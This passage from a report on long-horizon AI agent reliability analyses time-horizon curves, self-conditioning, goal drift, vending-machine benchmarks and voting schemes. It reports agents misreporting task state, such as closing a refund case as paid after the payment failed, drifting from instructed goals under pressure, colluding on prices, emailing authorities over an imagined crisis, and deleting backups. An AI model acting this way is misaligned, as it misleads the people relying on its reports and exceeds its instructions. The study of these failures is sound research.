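| Success on a 10-hour task | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on a 20-hour task | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 99% horizon | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

A lower k means the agent succeeds more often on tasks longer than its 50 percent horizon and less often on shorter ones. For example, if a shop used such an agent for refunds that take a clerk five minutes each, the agent would fail on about one in 170 under a constant hazard and about one in 26 with a k of 0.6.

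Neither figure is reliable. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's for 14 language models, and each curve fitted better for seven of them. Yet according to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99 percent horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he says the data do not show which curve is right, so 99 percent horizons are "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that telling the two curves apart could take more than 10,000 to 20,000 easy tasks. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon, partly because a few broken tasks could distort it.

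A curve can be badly wrong this far from the data. If the last column of the table were right, a person with a ten-hour horizon would fail more than 1 percent of the time on any task longer than 0.4 seconds. Research that METR cites suggests that people fail at trivial tasks only about 0.5 to 1 percent of the time.

### A falling hazard without safer runs

Hamilton reads a k below 1 as a sign that models do not accumulate errors and even get better as they work through a task. If so, an agent that got through the first hour of a task without failing would be less likely to fail in the second. The data cannot show this, because METR records whether each run succeeded but not when it went wrong. The curve compares short tasks with different, longer ones, and Hamilton warns that length and difficulty are hard to separate in these tasks.

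Mixing easy and hard tasks produces the same kind of curve, as Ord had pointed out in a 2025 footnote. Suppose half the tasks at every length are easy, with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, and half are hard, with a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours. Suppose also that both kinds have a constant hazard.

| Length of task | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 98% | 84% | 91% |
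| 10 hours | 84% | 18% | 51% |
| 20 hours | 71% | 3% | 37% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 0.1% | 25% |

From ten hours on, the last column is close to the curve with a k of 0.6, even though no single run becomes safer over time. In that column alone, the hazard appears to fall from 9.5 percent an hour at the start to 2.4 percent after 20 hours, because nearly all the runs that survive that long are on easy tasks.

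Real tasks do seem to be mixed in this way. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance of success on each task, six runs would have all succeeded or all failed on only about 3 percent of them. Much of the decline in METR's curves therefore occurs because longer tasks are more often ones the model cannot do at all.

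The same effect may explain part of the gap between models and people. The human curve combines people of different ability, whereas each model has its own curve. Ord noted that a group of people who each have a constant hazard would also produce a curve that falls more slowly than an exponential. The low human k is therefore only weak evidence that people are better at correcting their mistakes, although they may well be.

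Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for a model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and let the data determine how difficulty rises with human time. They found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. If the hazard were constant, a model would be 15 times as likely to fail a 30-minute task as a 2-minute one, when both risks are small. Their curves predicted results on tasks left out of the calculation better than METR's did. They conclude that raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

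### Repeated runs on longer tasks

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. Each model attempted every task three times in each of two harnesses, giving 23,392 completed runs. One harness let the agent keep notes, which lowered scores on the longer tasks for six models and made little difference for the other four. The table gives pass@1 in the harness without notes.

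| Estimated human time | Average of ten models | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 92.9% | 75.8% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 92.9% | 47.5% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% | 84.8% | 22.2% |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% | 79.8% | 34.3% |

All ten models did worse on the longest tasks than on the shortest, in line with METR's results. Scores on short tasks also poorly predicted scores on long ones. Llama 3.3 70B scored almost the same as Qwen3 30B on the shortest tasks but 20 points higher on the longest.

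The paper's central claim is that success falls faster than independent steps would predict, but eight of the ten models did better than its example calculation predicts. The calculation treats tasks of 30 to 120 minutes as four times as long as the shortest ones. The paper's example is Qwen3 30B, which passed 75.8 percent of the shortest tasks and so should have passed 0.758^4, or 33 percent, of the longer ones. It passed only 22 percent. By the same calculation, DeepSeek V3 should have passed 74 percent but passed 85 percent, and Mistral's 24-billion-weight model should have passed 30 percent but passed 63 percent.

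The decline is even slower when task length is measured in human time. Tasks of two hours or more are at least 24 times as long as those of up to five minutes, so at a constant hazard DeepSeek V3 would pass at most about 17 percent of them, but it passed 80 percent. The study's own figures therefore fit Hamilton's falling curve much better than the claim of an accelerating decline.

The models' scores, which give credit for completed subtasks, fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document tasks. Part of the explanation is again that task length is measured in human time. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

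Khanal and colleagues also found that the variance of results more than doubled from shorter to longer tasks for the four strongest models and shrank for the weakest. They recommend choosing models with a large increase, but this is poor advice. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, and it is highest when p is 50 percent. It therefore rises when a strong model's success rate falls from 94 to 83 percent, and shrinks when a weak model's falls from 18 to 5 percent. A model that stayed at 94 percent would be a better choice than one that fell to 83, but its variance would not increase. The variance reflects average success and does not show how often runs of the same task disagree. The pass^k measure helps to show that.

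The study's measure of "meltdown", meaning a collapse into incoherent behaviour, has a similar problem. It counts a meltdown when the variety of tools in five consecutive calls rises above 1.711 bits, which requires at least four different tools. An agent that lists a folder, reads two files, writes a fix and runs the tests could count as melting down, while one that repeats the same useless search would not. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate on the longest tasks, 19 percent, but this may only mean that it used a wider range of tools.

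Khanal and colleagues suggest that the decline occurs because an agent that makes one error tends to persist in it. Persistence makes recovery rarer, but it cannot push success below the p^t prediction if p already allows for recovery, because a run with an unrepaired error has failed whatever happens next. For success to fall below p^t, the later parts of a task would have to be harder even for agents that had got everything right up to then.

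The study gives some evidence that longer tasks are harder from the start. GLM-4.5 Air completed no subtasks in 1 percent of its runs on the shortest tasks and 25 percent of its runs on the longest. The model had completed few steps in those runs, so the tasks themselves may have been too hard. Some runs may also have hit the harness's limit of 120,000 input tokens, which affects long tasks most. To find out whether an agent becomes less accurate as a run goes on, researchers need tasks in which every step is equally hard, so that only a step's position in the run varies.

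## Why models lose the thread during a long run

Suppose the shop has the refund agent work through a whole day's requests in a single run. It handles the morning's cases correctly, but by the afternoon it is refunding orders that are too old. This is drift, a gradual departure within one run from the goal, the instructions or the true state of the task. Several problems can cause drift, and the developer can't do much about it until she knows which one she has.

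### Four kinds of drift

| Kind of drift | What the refund agent does | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Worse use of a long context | After 200 correctly handled cases, it misreads the refund limit more often | Errors become more common even if every earlier answer in the context is correct |
| Self-conditioning | It wrongly pays two late orders in the morning, then pays more and more of them | With the length held fixed, more mistakes in the history lead to more new ones |
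| Loss of the goal or an instruction | After many pleas from customers, it starts making exceptions that the shop has forbidden | Its choices consistently serve another goal, which it may state when asked |
| False belief about the state of the task | A payment fails, but it writes that the customer has the money and closes the case | Its account of the case differs from the shop's database, and correcting the account corrects its actions |

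One kind of problem can lead to another. An agent that overlooks an error message in a long context will be wrong about the payment, and may then repeat the mistake because its history now contains one. It is seldom clear from a finished log which problem came first, so researchers learn the most from experiments in which they change the history a model receives and observe what it does next.

### A running sum

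*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tests models on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. On every turn it receives one word, looks up the value, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If the first three words are "alone" (46), "doubt" (−64) and "adult" (84), the correct totals are 46, −18 and 66.

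The team gave this task to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to answer without written reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were almost always right on the first turn. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of them, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. If its accuracy had stayed at 99 percent on every turn, the share of runs without a mistake would not have fallen below half until turn 69. Larger models lasted longer, even though the smaller ones also had all the knowledge they needed.

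The models performed almost perfectly over long series when they only had to look up values or only had to add pairs of numbers. They did worse when they had to look up values and keep a running total at the same time. Setting the temperature to zero did not change this pattern.

The team also measured accuracy on each turn separately. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one mistake doesn't make every later turn count as wrong. Accuracy still fell as the run went on. Later turns are a little harder, because the total typically reaches several hundred after 100 turns and larger numbers are harder to add. But the turns are much more alike in difficulty than the early and late parts of a software project.

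To find out why accuracy fell, the team replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so some of the decline came from context length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further when the history contained more errors. Context length cannot explain this further drop because it was the same in each comparison.

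Three much larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, so they had largely overcome the effect of length at that distance. Their accuracy still fell steadily as the share of errors in the history rose. The team attributes this to training, which teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another one. The same tendency is useful when a prompt contains correct examples for the model to follow.

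The share of runs that Qwen3-32B completed without a single mistake fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. Self-conditioning does not explain this drop, because until the first mistake the history contains no errors for the model to imitate. It matters only afterwards, when it can turn one wrong payment in a queue of refund requests into many.

### What thinking changes

When the Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before answering, they did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every answer in the history was wrong.

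Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete the task correctly and not just to continue the text. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn fresh. Written reasoning alone probably doesn't stop a model from conditioning on its earlier errors, because Gemma 3 models still did so when the team prompted them to work step by step.

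The team found no references to earlier answers in the thinking models' reasoning. The models presumably added up all the words again, since one new word is not enough to work out the total. Starting over is a good way to avoid old mistakes in arithmetic, but it does not help an agent that has already sent a payment or overwritten a file.

In a separate experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave models all the words in one turn and looked for the longest list the models could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time.

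| Model | Longest list |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words |
| Grok 4 | 384 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words |

Under the p^t model, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps and Claude's to one in 1,900. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. Voting among several direct answers helped much less than reasoning did.

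These lengths show how much thinking helps with a long calculation, but not whether GPT-5 or Claude self-conditions, because a single turn contains no earlier answers. The team controlled both the thinking and the history only for the Qwen3 models. All the models are from 2025, so the lengths in the table are an outdated guide to what the best models can do.

The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. The team read failed runs that other researchers had annotated and looked for agents that kept repeating or building on their own mistakes. It found this in roughly 20 percent of failures on GAIA, 33 percent on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48 percent on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. But an agent can also repeat a search because it can't generate a better one, and nobody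 reran these cases with the early mistakes removed. The team acknowledges that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

A model's own earlier answers can also mislead it, even in a conversation of only a few turns. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into smaller pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and school maths.

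In one maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. The answer is five hours, because he gains only 12 an hour. When the problem is split across several messages, the user might mention the melting last. A model that has already worked out three hours then has to abandon that answer.

The researchers tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations, running each instruction ten times in each format. Scores were on average 39 percent lower when the instruction arrived in pieces over several turns. When the models received the same pieces together as a list, they kept about 95 percent of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. A long context is also an unlikely cause, because splitting an instruction over just two turns was enough to cause the problem in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the two models the researchers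 tested this way.

Laban and Hayashi divide the loss into lower aptitude and higher unreliability. Aptitude, their measure of ability, is a model's 90th-percentile score over ten runs of the same instruction. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. On average, aptitude fell by 16 percent, while unreliability rose by 112 percent, to about 50 points.

The measure exaggerates this contrast. Four of the six tasks have only two possible scores, 0 and 100. If a model goes from ten successes in ten runs to two, its 90th-percentile score is still 100, so it appears to have lost no ability, while its unreliability jumps from 0 to 100. Most people would say that a model that now fails four times out of five has become worse at the task. Still, some runs succeeded, which shows that the models often could solve the problem in this format.

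The researchers found that models often proposed a full solution too early, filled in missing details with guesses, and then relied too much on that first attempt. The models also paid less attention to what the user said in the middle of the conversation. In this report's terms, an early guess had become a false belief about what the user wanted.

Lowering the temperature helped much less when the instruction arrived in pieces than when the model received it all at once. At temperature zero, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 points with complete instructions, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 with instructions in pieces and the simulated user still sampling at temperature 1. Setting the simulated user to zero as well still left unreliability at around 30 points. A different word early in a conversation leads to a different guess, and the later turns build on that guess.

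Reasoning did not help either. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. Their answers were on average 33 percent longer than the other models' answers, and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions. A difference between the tasks may explain why this result does not match the running-sum result. Each turn of the running sum gives the model an exact instruction, so it can ignore its old answers and calculate again. In the split conversations, the model has to notice that it answered before it had enough information.

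The simulated users made this test somewhat artificial. They revealed at most one detail per turn, and the models did not know that more details would follow. Simulation errors appeared in fewer than 5 percent of the conversations that people checked. The strongest models tested were from spring 2025, and newer models may be better at asking questions before they answer.

### When the agent stops pursuing its goal

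Goal drift is harder to measure, because an agent can make poor choices while still trying to follow its instructions. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) built a stock-trading simulation in which two goals require different purchases. An agent manages a portfolio with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. It then receives news and emails that favour the other goal, but never a direct order to switch. If the part of its budget spent on stocks that suit its assigned goal falls from 80 percent without this pressure to 60 percent with it, its drift score is the difference, 0.2.

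The team tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all from 2024. When the agents were simply told to maximise profit, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. A more forceful instruction to ignore everything else almost eliminated the drift. Messages that appealed to the models' trained tendency to be helpful, for example to pension funds, were more effective at causing drift than blunt demands, which suggests why a customer's hard-luck story might work on a refund agent.

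Drift was worse in another version of the experiment, where the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a step towards reducing emissions, then switch back. The longer it had pursued profit, the more it drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet held to its goal almost perfectly after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Models failed to sell old shares more often than they bought the wrong new ones. When the team asked them to state their goal at the end, the models that had drifted most were also the most likely to name the wrong one. Their answers are better evidence than their trades alone that they had lost track of the goal.

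Arike and colleagues tested whether distance from the original instruction caused the drift by replacing the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most drift scores were much lower. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings, and drift rose with the number of such replies. They concluded that models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour. That fits self-conditioning, but the second test is rough because a model that copies gibberish cannot call its tools, so it gets a high drift score without pursuing any other goal. They call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

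In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the trading test with newer models. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed practically no drift during 30 steps under pressure, but GPT-4o mini still drifted. The original experiment is therefore a poor guide to how these newer models behave when they start with a clean history.

The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Models that reasoned first resisted the drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In a longer version with a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered within ten steps. This can happen in practice, for instance, when a developer replaces a cheap model with a stronger one halfway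 through a job and the new model inherits the history.

Many of the other models correctly identified the goal and invested new money in line with it, but kept shares left over from the earlier phase. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions said to use the whole budget, but it could equally be a failure to undo earlier investments after a change of plan. GPT-5-mini drifted under a vaguer instruction but not under one that explicitly included the shares it already held, which suggests that part of the measured drift came from ambiguity.

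The results also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the instructions told agents to put insured patients first, while the pressure pushed them to treat the sickest first. A model that departs from the instructed goal may still remember it but object to it. Each trading experiment had only ten runs per model, and the emergency room only five. The takeover test under pressure also started from a single run by GPT-4o mini, so another history might have produced a different ranking.

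These experiments and the running-sum results suggest that a bad history can mislead a model even if it handles long histories well. Thinking reduces the effect but does not always remove it. The newest model in any of these controlled tests is GPT-5.1, from November 2025, so it is uncertain how much the models of late 2026 still show the effect.

### Vending-Bench and false beliefs

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a paper from the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, studied a longer and messier task. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. It pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email, sets prices and collects the money. Each of these jobs is easy, but a full run has 2,000 messages and uses about 25 million tokens.

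Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory over five runs. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, finished with $844. But Claude's worst run ended with $476 and no sales. In its best run, it tracked inventory and average daily sales for each product and noticed that it sold more at weekends.

The worst breakdown came in Claude's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days. It began with a small mistake that checking the delivery date would have prevented: Claude treated its orders as delivered while they were still on the way, so its attempts to stock the machine failed. It also treated ten days without sales as the condition for the business failing, when the real condition was ten days without paying the daily fee. It searched for a support team that did not exist, sent emails about a "critical system failure", and announced that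 it was closing the business. When the fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI.

Other breakdowns were less dramatic. o3-mini ran the business well earlier on, but then spent long periods waiting for the next day without restocking or contacting suppliers. On average, every model eventually stopped selling anything.

Backlund and Petersson found no clear relationship between these failures and the moment when the context window filled up. They took this as a sign that memory limits were not the cause, but the finding only rules out a sudden collapse as soon as the window is full. The agent received only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history, so the window probably filled early in most runs and stayed full. A breakdown could come long after that moment and still result from something the agent could no longer see. The agent also had a notepad and searchable storage, but Claude wrote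 long daily summaries in the notepad and never read them again.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money in the agent's account at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

Models have improved enough to keep a business going through such a year. In a talk documented by AI Engineer (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest balance in runs of about 2,000 turns, ahead of GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5. In a version with competing machines, Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is less than a fifth of the human estimate, although competition makes the two figures hard to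 compare. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it, which looks more like a business tactic than a model losing track of its task.

A low balance is therefore no longer strong evidence of drift, because an agent may stay coherent all year and still choose poor prices. *AutoVend* (2026) has the same limitation. It tests agents on a network of vending machines that share a warehouse, with a charge for every restocking visit, and four of its five agents did worse than a simple program with fixed inventory rules. The program may have done better because it cannot forget its rules, or just because those rules were better than the agents' decisions. To tell which, researchers would have to compare the agents' assumptions about stock and deliveries with the simulator's records.

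### Sorting failures into types

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, attempted a broader survey of how agents fail. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, computer operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. They lengthened tasks that agents could already do by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. They collected 3,132 runs from GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both from 2025, of which 1,995 failed. A language model then sorted the failures into seven types.

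| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | A command fails for lack of permission, and the agent continues as if it had worked |
| Instruction | The agent changes the permissions of every file, ignoring an exception for the user's own |
| False assumption | The agent invents a name and email address to complete a form |
| Planning error | The agent deletes a backup before it has finished moving the data |
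| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent filters for new products but later puts a renewed one in the cart, with the condition still in its context |
| History error accumulation | An early table wrongly includes deleted records, and every later analysis uses that table |
| Memory limitation | Earlier figures no longer fit in the context, so the agent loses them |

In the robot tests, the model wrote its complete plan in advance and the simulator then carried it out. The GPT-5 models' success rate fell from 93 percent on the shortest tasks to 41, 26 and 7 percent on successively longer ones, and Claude 4 Sonnet's fell from 96 percent to 26, 11 and 4 percent. The decline shows that long plans are hard to write, but it cannot show that a model lost track of the task partway through, because the model saw nothing of the run.

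The researchers built the website and operating-system tasks from ones that GPT-5-mini had solved perfectly in a baseline run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so part of the first drop would have appeared even if the tasks had stayed the same.

Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. Planning errors are the most common type overall, accounting for 65 percent of GPT-5-mini's failures and 47 percent of Claude's. Memory limitations account for 18 percent of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 2 percent of Claude's. Claude's failures more often came from misjudging its environment. However, the paper breaks these shares down by domain and model, not by task length, so they do not show that planning and memory failures make up a growing share as tasks get longer. One chart gives the same totals but labels the models GPT-4o mini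 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so there is some doubt about which models produced the failures.

The labels are moderately reliable. Two experts sorted the same 40 failures and reached a kappa of 0.61, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, if they would have agreed on 40 percent of cases by chance, a kappa of 0.61 means they agreed on about 77 percent. The language model agreed more closely with one human annotator, at 0.84, than the two experts did with each other. The model may have learned one person's way of applying the categories, and its higher agreement doesn't make the categories any clearer.

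Accumulated errors make up only 0.1 percent of failures in the operating-system tasks and none elsewhere, whereas Sinha and colleagues saw something like self-conditioning in 20 to 48 percent of failures. The tasks differ, but differences in labelling probably explain more of the gap. Wang and colleagues label their example runs by the cause nearest to the point where the run went wrong, and an agent that builds on an old mistake will often make a visible planning error at that point. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often self-conditioning causes real failures.

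### Systematic failures that vary from run to run

Wang and colleagues write that agents on long tasks often fail in "systematic yet non-obvious ways". Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rises as models reason or act for longer, meaning that their errors become more variable. Both can be true, because failures can belong to a few recurring types even if nobody can tell which run will fail or at which step. The refund agent might lose track of the 30-day limit in one run out of six, at a different point each time. The type of failure would be the same, but a developer who reran the task would usually see it succeed.

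HORIZON's results varied considerably across three repetitions of the robot tests. The standard deviation of the GPT-5 models' success rate was 6 percentage points on the shortest tasks, 17 and 23 on the next two lengths, and 6 on the longest. Some of this variation is expected, because pass-or-fail results vary most when the success rate is near 50 percent. The researchers would need to report how often the same task failed in all three repetitions to show whether the failures are systematic in the stronger sense.

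Self-conditioning could make runs differ even more. Suppose the refund agent handles 50 cases per run, with a 2 percent chance of a mistake on each case until its first mistake and a 20 percent chance on each case after that. It will make no mistakes in 36 percent of its runs and average nearly seven in the others. If the same total number of mistakes were spread randomly across all cases, only about 1 percent of runs would have none. A developer who tested this agent a few times might see one run with no mistakes and another with many mistakes of the same kind, even though the model and instructions were the same.

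## What reduces these failures, and at what cost

A developer who cannot make an agent fully reliable can still reduce the effect of its mistakes by taking a majority vote over several runs or adding checks to catch errors. Which method works depends mainly on whether the agent makes a given mistake on every run or only on some.

### Averaging and voting

The simplest method is to ask the model several times and combine the answers. Hägele and colleagues tested this with o4-mini on the science questions of GPQA. They collected 320 answers to each question, each giving a probability for every option, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. They then measured how much the averages differed across ten groups with no answers in common. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, but bias did not change.

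If squared bias and variance each contribute 0.1 to an agent's error, averaging four answers reduces the total from 0.2 to 0.125, and averaging 32 reduces it to 0.103. Averaging more answers can't bring the total below the 0.1 that comes from squared bias.

Voting is most worthwhile when single answers are often wrong. Taking the majority of five decisions cut the refund agent's errors from one case in six to 3.5 percent. Suppose a decision costs 10 cents and a wrong refund costs the shop $40. The four extra decisions then cost 40 cents per case and save about $5.25. If the agent errs only once in 100 cases, they save about 40 cents, the same as they cost. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) reports a similar pattern in published results. Voting raised accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems by 17.9 points in the original experiments by Xuezhi Wang and colleagues, but the gain shrinks as a model's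 single answers improve.

### Errors that the samples share

These calculations assume that the answers go wrong independently, which they rarely do. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition maths, gives a formula for how many independent votes N attempts are worth:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. If ρ is 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes, and adding more attempts can never raise that above 1/ρ, or about 3.3. The ShellBench results for GPT-6 Astra imply a correlation of about 0.63 between attempts at the same task, so eight attempts would be equivalent to about 1.5 votes.

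In the maths study, instructions to start with small cases in some attempts and to work backwards in others did not help. They were meant to make the attempts differ more, so that the mistakes would differ too.

Using different models does not guarantee independent errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of the questions correctly, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. The paper attributes this gap to shared errors, but the vote also counted the weakest model's answers as much as the strongest's, which probably lowered the score too.

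Using a group of models chosen for their differences reduces wrong answers a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models selected for diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. On WorldSense, they gave 3.2 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 4.6. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 but also 1.2 fewer right ones, so they left 5.5 more questions unanswered. This is worthwhile if a person can take over the unanswered questions.

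Voting can also be a poor use of computing power. In the running-sum task, Sinha and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B give several direct answers on each turn and took the majority. They sampled enough answers to use as many tokens as the same model would have used to reason step by step. Voting improved the results only slightly and did not match a larger model answering directly, let alone step-by-step reasoning. One likely reason is that all the answers on a turn start from the same history, including any mistakes in it.

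### Voting at every step

Voting can work far better when each vote decides one small step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading reasoning models had previously handled only five or six discs before their success rate collapsed.

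The team's system, MAKER, uses separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini for each move. Each call receives the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns one move and the new position. The system repeats the call until one answer leads every other by k votes, then passes the new position from that answer to the next step.

Suppose each vote is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative. Any sequence of votes in which the wrong answer wins has a mirror image in which the right answer wins. The mirror image contains k more right votes and k fewer wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely. The chance of choosing the wrong move is therefore

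step error = 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

The table shows the result for a model that is right 99 percent of the time on each vote.

| Lead needed (k) | Error per step | Success over a million steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Adding one vote to the required lead makes errors about 99 times rarer but adds only about one model call per step. With a required lead of five votes, the model would have a 90 percent chance of completing a billion steps.

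MAKER solved the 20-disc puzzle without error, using a lead of three votes. GPT-4.1 mini was wrong on roughly one short answer in 1,000, so by the formula a lead of three was more than enough. Voting multiplied the number of calls by only about three. The team chose this small model because stronger reasoning models would have cost thousands of dollars more.

The errors also had to be nearly independent. In two test runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. But a few moves in the full puzzle were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The system discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. About one in ten answers longer than 700 tokens was wrong, and discarding suspicious answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

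The method requires someone to know how to divide the task into small steps. If one call had to make 1,000 moves at 99 percent accuracy per move, only about one answer in 23,000 would get every move right, and two correct answers would almost never turn up to outvote the rest. In Towers of Hanoi, the prompt supplied the strategy, and a short list of disc positions contained everything the next call needed. Few office tasks divide so neatly. The team acknowledges that a short computer program can also solve the puzzle perfectly, and used it only to test whether a long chain of model calls can be reliable.

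### Steps the model usually gets wrong

A slightly different puzzle, Checkers Jumping, shows what happens when errors are not independent. The player swaps two blocks of coloured pieces on a row by sliding and jumping them. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave o4-mini the winning strategy and a separate call for each move, as in MAKER. They tested it without voting, with voting that required a lead of three votes, and with their own method, which looks several moves ahead. The table shows how often each version solved the puzzle.

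| Pieces in each block | Moves | One answer per move | Voting | Looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

With voting, one model completed a million moves, while o4-mini could not complete 195. On most moves o4-mini was almost never wrong, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, and more votes make an error on those moves more likely. If the model is right 40 percent of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the wrong move wins 77 percent of the time when the winner must lead by three votes, and 98 percent when it must lead by ten. Later calls cannot detect the mistake because each call is given only the current position.

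When the first votes disagree, LEAD asks the model to predict the next eight moves, since a wrong move can lead to a contradiction a few moves later. This made o4-mini slightly less accurate on easy moves and more accurate on the hardest. But LEAD accepts a move at once if all the first votes agree, so it cannot catch a mistake the model makes every time. Different models struggled with largely different moves, so mixing models might help more here than it did on Colombian law. Pushkin and Abbé suggest mixing models but did not test it.

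### Checks outside the model

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the Colombian law questions. A reliable check could pick out those right answers, which a vote could not do. A check also works on errors that the model always repeats, because it doesn't depend on how often the model gives an answer.

Suppose an agent writes a correct program 80 percent of the time. The tests accept every correct program and one in ten faulty ones. If the agent retries until a program passes, 2.4 percent of the accepted programs are faulty, and it needs 1.2 attempts on average. Taking the majority result of three independent attempts would be wrong about 10 percent of the time, and programs are seldom similar enough to vote on.

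The developer should limit the number of attempts. If the agent cannot solve the task at all, every program that passes is faulty, and after ten attempts there is a 65 percent chance that at least one has passed. After two or three failures it is usually better to ask a person.

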